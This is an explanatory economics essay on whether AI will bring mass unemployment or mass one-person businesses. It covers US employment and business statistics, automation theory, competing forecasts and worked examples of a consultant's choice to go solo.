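# Will widespread AI bring mass unemployment or mass self-employment?

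## What counts as self-employment, a small business and unemployment?

Self-employment is work for one's own profit or fees instead of an employer's wage. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that can now write, program and analyze well enough to do part of many office jobs. Some people expect it to leave most workers without jobs, while others expect it to let those workers run one-person and small businesses, with AI tools doing the work of a staff. Both predictions are partly about official counts of unemployed people, self-employed people and businesses without employees. The definitions behind those counts differ from everyday usage, and a person who loses a job to AI can be counted in almost any category. Most of the detailed evidence comes from the United States.

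### People, tax returns and firms

The standard American count of the self-employed comes from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households, which the Census Bureau conducts for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. According to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), 164.2 million people had work in October 2026. About 16.5 million of them, one in ten, worked for themselves in their main job. Some 9.5 million of these were unincorporated, meaning that the law does not separate the owner from the business, as with a tutor who reports her fees on her own tax return. The other 7.0 million were incorporated, meaning that they had set up companies and were formally employed by them. Official tables therefore often place them among wage and salary workers, so a headline figure for "the self-employed" may leave out more than two-fifths of the total.

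The prediction of mass self-employment is mostly about the solo self-employed, which *AI and the American Workforce* (Palagashvili, 2026) defines as self-employed workers with no paid employees. The monthly release does not separate them from owners with staff. In the mid-2010s, roughly three in four self-employed Americans had no paid employees. The same share today would be about 12 million people.

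Business statistics count firms rather than people. The Census Bureau's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a nonemployer business as one that has no paid employees, is subject to federal income tax and takes in at least $1,000 a year ($1 in construction). The Bureau works from tax records and treats each business return as a firm. The Census Bureau (2026) counted 30,427,808 nonemployer businesses in 2023, with nearly $1.8 trillion in receipts, an average of about $59,000 each before expenses.

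There are nearly twice as many businesses without employees as there are self-employed people, even though some of those people have employees. This is partly because one owner can have several businesses, though partners can also share one. Side income explains more of the gap. The household survey counts a teacher who drives for a ride-hailing app on Saturdays as an employee, because teaching is her main job, but the tax data count her driving as a nonemployer business.

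*Business owners and the self-employed* (Goetz, Hyatt and colleagues, 2025) measured the overlap between self-employment and wage work by linking business tax filings to wage records. It found about 33 million people with some self-employment income in 2019, or 17.3 percent of workers, compared with only about 15 million in the household survey. More than half of the 33 million also earned a wage. People with self-employment income and no wage made up 7.8 percent of workers, or about 15 million. That is close to the survey's total, but the two groups differ because some people with a wage earn more from their business. Side income does not explain the whole gap between the records and the survey, since earlier research that compared survey respondents with their own tax records also found more self-employment in the records than in the answers.

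Goetz and colleagues describe a spectrum of nonemployer businesses, from contractors who serve one company and have little say over their work, through gig workers and freelancers with many customers, to owners who market a product and might one day hire. Tax data do not easily distinguish these groups, which seriously limits their use for identifying entrepreneurs who rely on AI. Recent growth in nonemployer businesses, for example, partly reflects more drivers. Taxi and limousine services accounted for nearly 122,000 of the net increase of about 616,000 between 2022 and 2023, or a fifth, according to the Census Bureau's *Number of U.S. Nonemployers Grew Faster Than Employer Businesses Nearly Every Year* (2025).

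An employer firm pays at least one employee. The Census Bureau (2025) counted about 5.9 million of them in 2023, out of 36.4 million businesses. The other 84 percent, called nonemployers, took in under 4 percent of total receipts. Other official counts of employer firms differ somewhat because they cover different firms and years. *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026), from the federal Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy, reports 6.4 million small employer firms in 2022. The office defines a small business as an independent business with fewer than 500 employees, so the term covers both a 400-person factory and a person who sings at weddings on weekends.

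| What is in the count | Unit | Number | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unincorporated self-employed, main job | People | 9.5 million | October 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Incorporated self-employed, main job | People | 7.0 million | October 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Anyone with self-employment income | People | 33 million | 2019 | Goetz and colleagues |
| Nonemployer businesses | Business tax returns | 30.4 million | 2023 | Census Bureau |
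| Employer firms | Firms | 5.9 million | 2023 | Census Bureau |

Business applications, which are requests for a federal tax identification number, do not belong in any of these rows. An application may never lead to sales, and more than two-thirds of nonemployer businesses in 2019 were sole proprietors who had no such number and used their Social Security number instead.

### Out of work, or out of the count

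People count as unemployed if they had no work in the survey week, were available for it, and had made a specific effort to find it in the previous four weeks. People awaiting recall from a layoff need not have searched. Receiving unemployment benefits does not affect whether someone counts as unemployed. The labor force is everyone aged 16 or over who is employed or unemployed, excluding people in the military or in institutions such as prisons. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that is unemployed. The participation rate is the labor force as a share of everyone aged 16 or over, with the same exclusions.

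The requirements for counting as employed are much looser. The Bureau of Labor Statistics classifies people as employed if they did any work for pay, or worked in their own business or profession, in the survey week. Imagine a town of 100 adults, with 59 employed, 3 unemployed and 38 neither working nor looking for work. If a company lays off one bookkeeper, the town's statistics depend on what she does next.

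| The bookkeeper | Employed | Unemployed | Outside the labor force | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still has her job | 59 | 3 | 38 | 4.8% | 62% |
| Looks for another job | 58 | 4 | 38 | 6.5% | 62% |
| Stops looking | 58 | 3 | 39 | 4.9% | 61% |
| Does one hour of paid freelance work | 59 | 3 | 38 | 4.8% | 62% |

If she stops looking for work, the unemployment rate hardly changes, but the participation rate falls. If she does an hour's bookkeeping for a neighbor's shop, neither rate changes, although she has lost nearly all her income. The unemployment rate can even fall without anyone finding work. If one of the three people who were already unemployed stopped searching before the layoff, it would drop from 4.8 to 3.3 percent.

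Other published figures cover some of this. In October 2026, 4.8 million Americans were working part time because their hours had been cut or they could not find full-time jobs, and 6.0 million people outside the labor force wanted a job. The freelancing bookkeeper would be counted among the 4.8 million if she told the interviewer she wanted full-time work and could not get it. But the monthly release has no separate category for people who work long hours for themselves at low pay only because nobody will hire them, which is one form of what economists call disguised unemployment.

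The monthly jobs figure in the news comes from a separate survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, which excludes the unincorporated self-employed. If a bookkeeper leaves a payroll job to freelance, the payroll count falls by one, but the household survey still counts the bookkeeper as employed. A large move into self-employment would show up as a gap between the two surveys, and anyone watching only the payroll count could mistake it for a loss of work.

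### Why automating tasks can raise or lower employment

Both predictions start from what AI can do. Economists usually treat a job as a bundle of tasks, so they don't assume that a job will disappear just because AI can do much of it. *Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses faults, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains the problem to the customer. If a machine writes the estimate, the plumber still has the other tasks to do.

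In a 2019 article, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo divided the consequences of automation into three effects. Displacement is the direct loss of work when machines take over a task and each unit of output needs less human labor. The productivity effect works against displacement, because cheaper production lets firms cut prices and sell more, which raises demand for the tasks that people still do. Reinstatement is the creation of new tasks for people. Autor and Thompson note that US statistical agencies did not recognize web designer as an occupation before 1990 or data scientist before 2018.

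The balance can go either way, as an invented example shows. Suppose a city's bookkeepers prepare 1,600 sets of accounts a month, each taking 10 hours. That is 16,000 hours of work, enough for 100 bookkeepers working 160 hours each. At $50 an hour, a set of accounts costs $500. AI then takes over four of the ten hours at negligible cost, and competition pulls the price down to $300. If orders stayed the same, 60 bookkeepers could do all the work and the other 40 would no longer be needed.

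Orders will probably rise at that price. If many small shops that never bought proper accounts start buying them, and orders double to 3,200, the work takes 19,200 hours and employment rises to 120. If nearly everyone who needed accounts was already buying them, orders might grow only to 2,000. The work then takes 12,000 hours, and employment falls to 75. New tasks could offset part of that fall. If the bookkeepers start selling cash-flow forecasts that need 2,400 hours of human checking a month, that adds 15 jobs, bringing the total to 90, still below the original 100.

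Leaving new tasks aside, employment breaks even at about 2,667 orders, an increase of two-thirds. Customers then spend the same total on accounts as before, $800,000 a month. If labor is the only cost and the hourly wage stays fixed, employment grows only if a lower price makes customers spend more in total, and we can't determine whether they will from the AI system itself.

Some occupations have shrunk and others have grown after computers took over part of their work. Autor and Thompson compare accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did routine work about 40 years ago that computers could take over. Employment of accounting clerks has since fallen by 32 percent, while their wages have risen by 39 percent. Employment of inventory clerks has grown by 175 percent, while their wages have fallen by 13 percent. Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to which tasks the computers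 took. Accounting software removed the simple filing and arithmetic, so the remaining work demanded more expertise and fewer people qualified for it. Scanners and inventory systems removed the difficult tracking and pricing, so more people could do the remaining work, which held wages down. If AI tools let a consultant or designer work without a staff, they may also let more people compete with her and hold down her pay, as happened with inventory clerks.

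The task model does not show whether workers are employees or self-employed. The 120 bookkeepers, or the 75, might all work for one large accounting firm, or each might be self-employed with their own clients. Whether AI changes that is a separate question from how much work is left.

### AI exposure and comparison groups

To decide where to look for AI's effects in real data, researchers use estimates of AI exposure, which is how much of an occupation's or industry's work AI can do or assist. Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published one widely used measure, the AI Occupational Exposure index, in 2021. They asked survey respondents how closely each of ten AI applications, such as image recognition and language modeling, related to each of 52 human abilities, such as written comprehension and manual dexterity. An occupation's score is the average of how closely AI relates to those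 abilities, weighted by how much the occupation relies on each.

Suppose the index covered only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure score of 0.9 and bodily strength with a score of 0.1. An accountant who relies on them in a ratio of four to one gets (4 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.1) ÷ 5, or 0.74. A roofer with the ratio reversed gets 0.26. The full index produces a similar ordering. In Palagashvili's ranking, which uses the full index, the ten most exposed occupations included management analysts, accountants and economists, and the ten least exposed included roofers, cement masons and dining room attendants.

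Other researchers rate tasks instead of abilities. In 2023, a team from OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania asked whether access to a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. AI companies can also count the tasks people use their chatbots for. Under any of these methods, a high score does not mean that workers will lose their jobs. Accounting could get the same score whether AI replaces accountants or helps them leave their firms and take clients on their own, so people on both sides of the argument can cite the same exposed occupations.

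Once occupations are ranked, researchers usually make a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a less affected group. For example, the number of solo self-employed accountants might rise from 100,000 to 130,000 after good AI tools arrive, while the number of solo self-employed roofers rises from 100,000 to 110,000. The accountants' increase is 30 percent, but something other than AI, perhaps cheaper credit, may be raising self-employment everywhere. Subtracting the roofers' 10 percent increase leaves 20 percentage points as the estimated effect of AI.

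That subtraction isolates the effect of AI only if the two groups would have grown at the same rate without it. Researchers check whether the groups moved together beforehand, which supports the assumption but cannot rule out a later shock to one of them. For example, a slump in house building would hold back roofers and make it look as if AI had increased self-employment among accountants. Palagashvili, whose own comparisons have this form, calls them descriptive and says they cannot rule out such sector-specific shocks. The method also misses any effect that is the same for both groups. If AI made the whole country richer, and roofers gained as much work from it as accountants did, the estimated effect would be zero.

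### The long decline of self-employment, and unemployment now

Self-employment used to be the norm, and in poor countries it still is. Roughly four in five workers in the lowest-income countries are self-employed, mostly on small farms and in petty trade, compared with about one in eight in rich countries. Economic growth has generally moved people into wage jobs, because large organizations with expensive equipment could pay more than most people could earn alone. Technology sometimes forced this shift brutally. Autor and Thompson cite the handloom weavers and frame knitters of the Industrial Revolution, whose small workshops quickly gave way to factories after 1815. If AI led to mass self-employment, it would reverse this pattern.

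In the late 1940s, when the United States still had millions of family farmers, nearly one in five workers was self-employed. The unincorporated self-employed were just under 10 percent of the employed by 1967 and 5.8 percent in October 2026. Some of the later decline occurred because more owners now incorporate. With incorporated owners included, the share was about 11 percent in 1966 and is 10 percent now. Changes in survey methods make that comparison inexact, but the large decline seems to have ended by the 1960s.

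In tax records, by contrast, the number of nonemployer businesses nearly doubled, from 15.4 million in 1997 to 29.8 million in 2022, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy. Census Bureau figures show that their number grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year from 2012 to 2023, compared with 1.1 percent for employer businesses. Most of that growth came before the current generation of AI tools. The increase is consistent with a flat share of people self-employed in their main job if much of it was side work, and Goetz and colleagues find that combining a wage with self-employment has become more common.

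Mass unemployment has not arrived. The US unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 and the participation rate 61.8 percent, each down a tenth of a point from October, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). Payrolls shrank by 6,000. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the lower unemployment rate to people leaving the labor force, which lost about 178,000 members that month. The unemployment rate can fall this way when job-seekers give up, but one month is weak evidence that they did, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics treats a monthly change in employment in the household survey as statistically significant only at about 650,000. The labor force also shrank by 1 million over the year, which is harder to dismiss as noise. Some of those people may have given up on finding work, but net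 immigration was also close to zero, which alone would hold the labor force down as older workers retired.

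## Who expects mass unemployment, who expects mass self-employment, and why?

US unemployment is still near 4 percent, so the case for either future depends on arguments about what AI will do next. Several of the people making those arguments sell AI, invest in it or run businesses that would gain if others believed them.

### Forecasts of mass unemployment

The best-known warning comes from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. He expected losses in technology, finance, law, consulting and other office professions.

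*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, summarizes why Amodei thinks AI differs from earlier technologies. The earlier ones improved over decades, affected particular sectors, and left people obvious things to do, such as loading raw materials into the machines. In his view, AI has improved within a few years and threatens junior staff in many fields at once, so a laid-off paralegal might face the same problem in accounting or marketing. Its weaknesses are also disappearing quickly, so workers can't rely on moving to the tasks it still does badly. Amodei would "bet pretty strongly against" new jobs fully replacing the lost ones.

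Amodei's tone has since softened. *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported the change from an Anthropic event for financial firms in May 2026. A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" that AI causes "significant enduring job loss", perhaps as an intrinsic result of how broadly it copies human thinking. In September, Anthropic published scenarios in which up to one in five US white-collar jobs could go within four years (Jassem, 2026, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*). That is a share of all white-collar jobs, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier figure of half of entry-level jobs.

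Anthropic has a commercial interest both in warning of job losses and in softening those warnings. Saying that software can replace half of junior office staff advertises the software, while talk of layoffs can alarm customers and voters. IT Home's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (2026) relays a Business Insider report that links AI executives' gentler language to their companies' planned stock market listings. Amodei says he gave the warnings so that governments and companies could prepare.

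Other forecasters go further. According to a Fortune headline from early 2026, the head of Microsoft's AI business expected AI to automate all white-collar work within 18 months. Tawil cites a report from Senator Bernie Sanders's office warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million jobs over ten years, or about three-fifths of current US employment. The economist Anton Korinek thinks labor could become "optional for the economy" if companies succeed in building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual work.

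*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), the most detailed account of mass unemployment, is a fictional memo from June 2028. The investment research firm Citrini Research wrote it from an idea by the investor Alap Shah. In the memo, US unemployment has reached 10.2 percent and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

One company in the memo used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI. It now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI, so the total has fallen from $105 million to $90 million. Because replacing staff with AI saves money, a slump in sales gives the company a reason to buy more AI. The people it laid off spend less, so other companies lose sales and replace their own staff to protect their profits. Citrini sees "no natural brake" on this loop. In past waves of automation, displaced workers moved to new jobs that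 needed a human, but in the memo AI also improves at the tasks they would move to.

The trading firm Citadel Securities replied within days with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which pointed out that job postings for software engineers were up 11 percent on the year. Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026) describes the firm's theoretical objections. Citadel argued that replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power than companies now use, and that this demand would raise the price of computing, perhaps until people were cheaper for some tasks. It also objected that the money saved on wages does not vanish. Citrini's imaginary company cut its payroll by $30 million, with $15 million going to AI suppliers and $15 million left for profits or lower prices. Total spending collapses only if the people who receive that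 $30 million spend hardly any of it.

This is a good argument against a collapse in total spending, but the people who lost their jobs could still be worse off. The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky compared Citrini's scenario to Britain's early Industrial Revolution, when output per person grew while wages stagnated. Something similar could happen without the financial crisis in Citrini's scenario.

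Citrini calls its memo "a scenario, not a prediction". For the scenario to come true, unemployment would have to rise about six percentage points from its November 2026 level in roughly a year and a half. Citrini writes for investors, and Shah is an AI entrepreneur and investor, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*.

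### Forecasts of mass self-employment

Bill Gross founded Idealab, a Californian company that has started and funded other companies since 1996. He wants people who lose their jobs to AI to use it to start businesses. He told Pringle (2026), in *U.S. labor force may resemble China's army of one-man companies*, that the United States could have 30 million one-person companies. He got the number from investors who told him that China has that many, although *AI-powered firms* (Metteo, 2026) puts the Chinese total at just over 16 million.

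The United States already has more than 30 million nonemployer businesses, so reaching Gross's figure would not in itself be a change. If the companies were all "very profitable," as he hopes, that would be a big change, because most of the existing ones are small and many are side work. Gross also wants to create 100 million jobs, which 30 million one-person companies could not do unless most of them hired people. He may be counting other countries, since only 28 percent of recent visitors to his website were American.

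Gross describes what he thinks could happen but gives no date. He also has a stake in it, because his current venture, Idealab Studio, gives away 1.2 million AI-generated business ideas and offers funding and tools to people who want to pursue them.

Allison Schrager, an economics columnist, makes a more modest case in *Permanent WFH is AI's best promise yet* (2026). She traces the long decline of self-employment to factories, which needed many workers in one place at the same time. Online marketplaces and apps had already made it cheaper to work alone again. AI lowers the cost further because it can give basic legal advice, act as an assistant, and edit documents and videos. She concedes that it may also reduce jobs at big employers.

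Her argument explains why more people could start businesses, but not how many will or what they will earn. She notes that many recently founded businesses will neither hire anyone nor make the founder rich. Americans also get most of their health insurance, sick leave and unemployment benefits through employers, so a person who leaves a job to work alone gives up more than a wage.

A stronger version comes from China. In *一人公司* ("One-Person Company"), Zhao Zeming (2026) argues that if AI does the work, everyone will have to become an entrepreneur. Zhao, who develops AI tools and so has an interest in the idea, thinks that a company's internal coordination costs grow faster than its size, while one person directing AI avoids nearly all of them. The next section examines the economics of this claim. He also describes its limits. The owner still has to make the decisions, which caps the size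 of the business, and the model suits digital products better than physical ones. The greatest obstacle, he says, is still finding customers, since AI can make a product that nobody buys.

Predictions of one-person billion-dollar companies get more attention than any of these. Amodei has predicted such a company, and says teams of a few people are already building businesses with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Sina Finance's *AI助力“一人公司”崛起* (2026) describes Ben Broca, who founded a company alone in California in December 2025 and now has 10,000 paying customers and no employees. He expects about $10 million in revenue this year. The article also cites data from the payments company Stripe showing that the number of solo operators on its platform with more than $1 million in annual revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025.

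These cases show that one person can now run a large business, but they are weak evidence about mass self-employment. A thousand one-person billion-dollar companies would make only a thousand people self-employed. If each took its customers from a competitor with 500 staff, up to 500,000 jobs could be lost.

### Adjustment without mass unemployment

The economist Tyler Cowen expects neither outcome. "AI will not bring mass unemployment," he told an AI conference in New York in May 2026, though he expects it to change most jobs. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top economist Tyler Cowen on the biggest problem of the AI age*, reports that Cowen bases this view on an estimate that government, higher education, healthcare and nonprofits, which make up 40 to 50 percent of the US economy, will be very slow to adjust. He therefore expects AI to raise annual growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent, not to the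 20 or 40 percent some people in Silicon Valley predict.

An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would leave the economy about 5 percent larger after ten years than it would otherwise be. That is a lot of money, but it's far from Citrini's upheaval. Slow adoption would also protect many jobs for a while, since a hospital that is slow to use AI won't quickly replace people with it.

Cowen thinks that lawyers, consultants and finance partners may lose income and status to people who take the initiative and learn to use AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He does not say whether the people who gain will work for themselves, though this sounds a little like a forecast of more entrepreneurs.

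### What the forecasters disagree about

Tawil sorts opinion about AI and work into three camps. The "alarmed", including Amodei, expect AI to replace a large part of white-collar labor over roughly the next decade. The "patient" expect a similar process to take several decades, because AI remains unreliable and companies reorganize slowly. The "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. They include Marc Andreessen, a technology venture capitalist, who writes that technology "doesn't destroy jobs and never will".

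According to Tawil, the camps disagree mainly about two things. One is how fast AI will improve and how fast employers will adopt it. Each side can cite a test result. Expert judges rated the work of OpenAI's GPT 5.4 as equal to or better than a professional's on 83 percent of 220 office tasks. But on freelance projects that would take a person several days, the best AI system matched human quality only about 4 percent of the time. Both results date from March 2026, and newer models have since come out.

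The other dispute is over how much new work AI will create. In the bookkeeping example, employment held up only if lower prices brought in two-thirds more orders. The excited expect lower prices to raise demand that much in fields such as healthcare, education and software. They also expect people who save money elsewhere to spend it on services provided by humans, such as hospitality and personal training. The alarmed expect companies to put much of the savings into more automation, and they doubt that a laid-off analyst can easily become a builder or a therapist.

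Neither dispute settles whether the new work will be jobs or businesses. Tawil's paper discusses new AI-based companies mainly as a source of jobs for other people. Someone could agree with the excited camp about how much work there will be and still expect most of it to go to self-employed people. Asking whether each forecast expects jobs or self-employment separates the forecasts more clearly.

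| Forecast | By when | Enough paid work for people? | Jobs or businesses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, May 2025 | 2026 to 2030 | No, 10 to 20 percent unemployment | Not specified |
| Citrini, February 2026 | June 2028 | No, 10.2 percent unemployment | Low-paid service jobs and gig work |
| Cowen, May 2026 | No date | Yes | Not specified, but most jobs change |
| Zhao, July 2026 | No date | Yes, for people who learn to direct AI | Businesses |
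| Schrager, November 2026 | No date | Probably, with fewer jobs at big employers | More one-person businesses |
| Gross, November 2026 | No date | Yes | One-person businesses |

Both forecasts of mass unemployment include numbers and dates, so they can be proved wrong. None of the self-employment forecasts includes a date, and only one includes a number, which the United States has already reached.

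### The same amount of work, shared differently

Alex Tabarrok, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Cowen, thinks people alarmed about unemployment confuse the amount of work with how it is distributed. The blog's *AI, Unemployment and Work* (2026) points out that 40 percent unemployment and a three-day week involve the same number of working hours.

If 100 people each work 40 hours a week and AI takes over 1,600 of their 4,000 hours, the remaining 2,400 could go to 60 people working full time, while the other 40 look for jobs. Or all 100 people could work 24 hours each, which is three eight-hour days. As historical evidence, Tabarrok cites annual working hours in the United States, which fell by about 40 percent after 1870, from nearly 3,000 to about 1,800, without a matching rise in unemployment. People instead had shorter working weeks, longer childhoods and retirement.

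The equivalence holds for hours worked, but people need income to live. The table uses a pay rate of $30 an hour and adds a case in which all 100 people are self-employed but 40 of them can hardly find customers.

| How people share 2,400 hours | Weekly pay | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60 work 40 hours, 40 look for work | $1,200 for 60 people, nothing for 40 | 40% |
| 100 work 24 hours | $720 for everyone | 0% |
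| 60 work 39 hours, 40 work an hour and a half | $1,170 for 60 people, $45 for 40 | 0% |

In the three-day week, everyone loses 40 percent of their pay. To earn the old weekly $1,200 in 24 hours of work, they would need $50 an hour instead of $30. Hourly pay rose enormously after 1870, so people could afford to work less, but it might not rise if AI can do the same work cheaply.

Somebody also has to share out the hours. Tabarrok suggests that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more holidays, but employers may prefer more output. Lichtenberg (2026), in *You're looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, quotes a technology chief who cut an eight-hour task to two hours and now expects 20 hours' worth of work. For the self-employed, customers decide who gets the hours, and a public holiday doesn't help a freelancer who has no work. In the last row of the table,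 everyone has a business and nobody is officially unemployed, but 40 people are almost as badly off as the unemployed in the first row.

People used to earn $48,000 a week for the 1,600 hours of work that AI took over, and Tabarrok's comparison doesn't show who gets that money now. Raghuram Rajan, a finance professor, and Akhil Rajan, a law student, describe two possibilities in Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*. If a few AI companies dominate the market, they can charge high prices and keep much of the gain. If many similar AI systems compete, prices will be low, and the gain will go to the businesses that use AI and those businesses' customers. The Rajans think current trends favor competition. Competition would be better for one-person businesses, which would otherwise pay much of their income to their AI supplier.

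Cheap AI would not guarantee those owners a good living, however, because their competitors could buy it too. In Citrini's memo, coding agents let dozens of small teams launch food delivery apps, which compete so hard for drivers that they pass on 90 to 95 percent of each delivery fee. Business creation booms, but the owners make almost nothing. The memo also describes an Uber driver who earned $180,000 a year as a product manager until her employer laid her off. She started driving after searching for another job for six months, and now makes $45,000. Uber drivers in the United States generally count as self-employed, so she fits both the prediction of mass unemployment and the prediction of mass self-employment.

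## Why would AI move work from firms to one-person businesses?

Some people become self-employed because they lost a job, like the Uber driver in Citrini's memo, while others leave a job because they can earn more alone. The mass self-employment Gross and Zhao hope for would need many more people in the second group. Whether more people leave by choice depends on what a firm can offer that one person with AI tools can't.

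### The cost of using markets

A company could buy every hour of work from independent suppliers and employ nobody. Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why companies don't do this, and answered that "there is a cost of using the price mechanism". Someone has to find out what suppliers charge and negotiate a contract for each job. Economists now use the term "transaction costs" for the costs of finding, contracting with, checking and paying someone outside the firm. An employment contract replaces many of these separate contracts with one. The employee accepts a wage and agrees to follow instructions within limits, so the employer doesn't have to specify every task in advance.

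Suppose a magazine needs 200 illustrations a year, and the drawing itself costs the same whoever does it. Finding, briefing and paying a freelancer costs an extra $100 per illustration, or $20,000 a year. Managing a staff illustrator takes $12,000 of an editor's time a year, so the magazine hires one. If software cuts the $100 to $40, the total for freelancers drops to $8,000 a year and the magazine has a reason to switch to them.

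Coase also asked why one giant firm doesn't do everything. He argued that as a firm grows, each additional task costs more to organize, and managers make more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organizing one more task itself costs as much as paying another business to do it. He added that some people prefer running a small business to heading a department in a large one, so large firms may have to pay them more.

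Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions lower both costs. The telephone, for example, made it cheaper to deal with outsiders and also to manage a distant branch. Its effect on firm size depended on which cost fell more, and the same is true of AI.

### Minimum efficient scale

Even a professional who finds clients easily may be too small to compete. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which a business can produce at competitive cost, and it is large when the business has high costs that stay the same however much it sells.

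A consultancy might employ a researcher, a designer and a bookkeeper, who together cost $180,000 a year and can support up to six consultants. Support then costs $30,000 per consultant if there are six, $60,000 if there are three, and $180,000 if one consultant hires the same staff for herself. The minimum efficient scale, meaning the smallest size at which the cost per consultant is lowest, is six consultants.

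The economist Eric Rasmusen notes that if a business has a fixed cost and each further unit costs the same to make, its average cost keeps falling as output grows. Many industries would then end up with a single producer if large organizations weren't harder to manage than small ones.

### Who becomes an owner

Lucas (1978), in *On the Size Distribution of Business Firms*, explained firm size by differences in people's managerial talent. The market sorts people into managers and employees based on this talent. A talented manager makes everyone she supervises more productive, so she runs a larger firm, and her earnings rise more than in proportion to her talent.

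Lucas left out people who work alone. Medrano-Adán, Salas-Fumás and Sanchez-Asin added them in *Firm size and productivity from occupational choices* and found that solo workers come from the middle of the range of entrepreneurial skill. People with less skill earn most as employees, and those with more do best by hiring others. In the Spanish data they used, the solo self-employed made up about 12.5 percent of people working in the market economy outside agriculture, twice the share who were employers.

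In a hypothetical example of this sorting, every employee earns $60,000, a solo owner earns $10,000 for each point of skill, and an employer earns $1,000 times the square of her skill.

| Skill | As an employee | Working alone | As an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **$60,000** | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 8 | $60,000 | **$80,000** | $64,000 |
| 12 | $60,000 | $120,000 | **$144,000** |

People with skill between 6 and 10 work alone. If AI raises solo incomes by a fifth and nothing else changes, that range widens to 5 to 12, so some employees and some employers start working alone. If AI instead raises employers' profits by a quarter, the range narrows to 6 to 8.

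The range also widens if AI simply cuts salaries to $50,000. People with skill between 5 and 6 then go solo, but earn less than their old salaries. The number of solo businesses could therefore rise because working alone has become better or because jobs have become worse, and only earnings data can show which.

### How AI could favor working alone

AI could help people leave firms by replacing the support staff they shared there. Palagashvili explained this in an interview for the Hoover Institution (2026), having found that solo business applications grew faster in the sectors that use AI most. She said a consultant used to need a team for research, editing, presentations and scheduling, but can now leave and work alone because AI can do much of this. Palagashvili gives Claude analysis that she would once have given to a research assistant. Her interviewer, the economist Steven Davis, added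 that hiring even one employee brings paperwork and other overhead, which an owner avoids by using AI.

If AI did all the hypothetical consultancy's support work for a few thousand dollars per consultant, the minimum efficient scale would fall from six people to one.

AI could also make it cheaper for clients and independent workers to deal with each other. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) applies Coase's argument to AI agents that search, negotiate and make deals for people. Learning prices, writing contracts and checking that suppliers keep to them are mostly office tasks. An agent can do them at very low cost, even if that means asking many suppliers for quotes at once or negotiating for months. The chapter predicts large changes in what companies make themselves and what they buy. Agents will probably spread first where people already use human agents or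 large matching platforms, and freelance hiring is one of the chapter's examples.

Using AI to make deals easier to arrange also creates problems. When AI writes a tailored cover letter for every applicant, employers receive far more applications and find it harder to choose among them. The same could happen with freelancers' pitches. Shahidi and colleagues also expect some platforms to block their users' agents and supply agents that steer people toward whatever profits the platform. Freelancers might then spend less on finding clients but pay the platform more.

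Neither mechanism leads specifically to one-person businesses. Davis objected that the same reasoning predicts more small firms with a few employees, and Palagashvili agreed that this was equally plausible. An AI agent that can find and vet a solo designer can also find a design agency with eight staff.

### A consultant's choice

In this invented example, which ignores taxes, a consultant at the six-person firm earns $120,000. On her own she would work 1,800 hours a year, but she would spend 500 of them finding clients and chasing payments. She could bill the other 1,300 at $150 an hour, which comes to $195,000.

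She would have to buy research, design and bookkeeping from freelancers for $60,000, twice what the firm spends per consultant, because she can't keep a shared staff busy. Health and liability insurance would cost $20,000. Her income would also vary, and she would give up $15,000 a year to avoid that. She gains by leaving if

billed hours × hourly fee − support − insurance − cost of risk > salary.

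| | Before AI | AI cuts support costs | Fees then fall to $125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | $195,000 | $195,000 | $162,500 |
| Support | −$60,000 | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| Insurance | −$20,000 | −$20,000 | −$20,000 |
| Cost of risk | −$15,000 | −$15,000 | −$15,000 |
| **Value of working alone** | **$100,000** | **$145,000** | **$112,500** |
| Salary | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

She breaks even when support costs $40,000, so AI only has to cut her current support bill by a third. If it also saves her 100 hours of sales work and she can bill those hours, she earns another $15,000 and breaks even at $55,000. Someone who enjoys being her own boss would leave the firm even if support cost somewhat more.

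But fees will fall if enough other consultants leave their firms too. If support costs $15,000, she does better alone only while she can charge more than about $131 an hour, which is 13 percent below the original fee.

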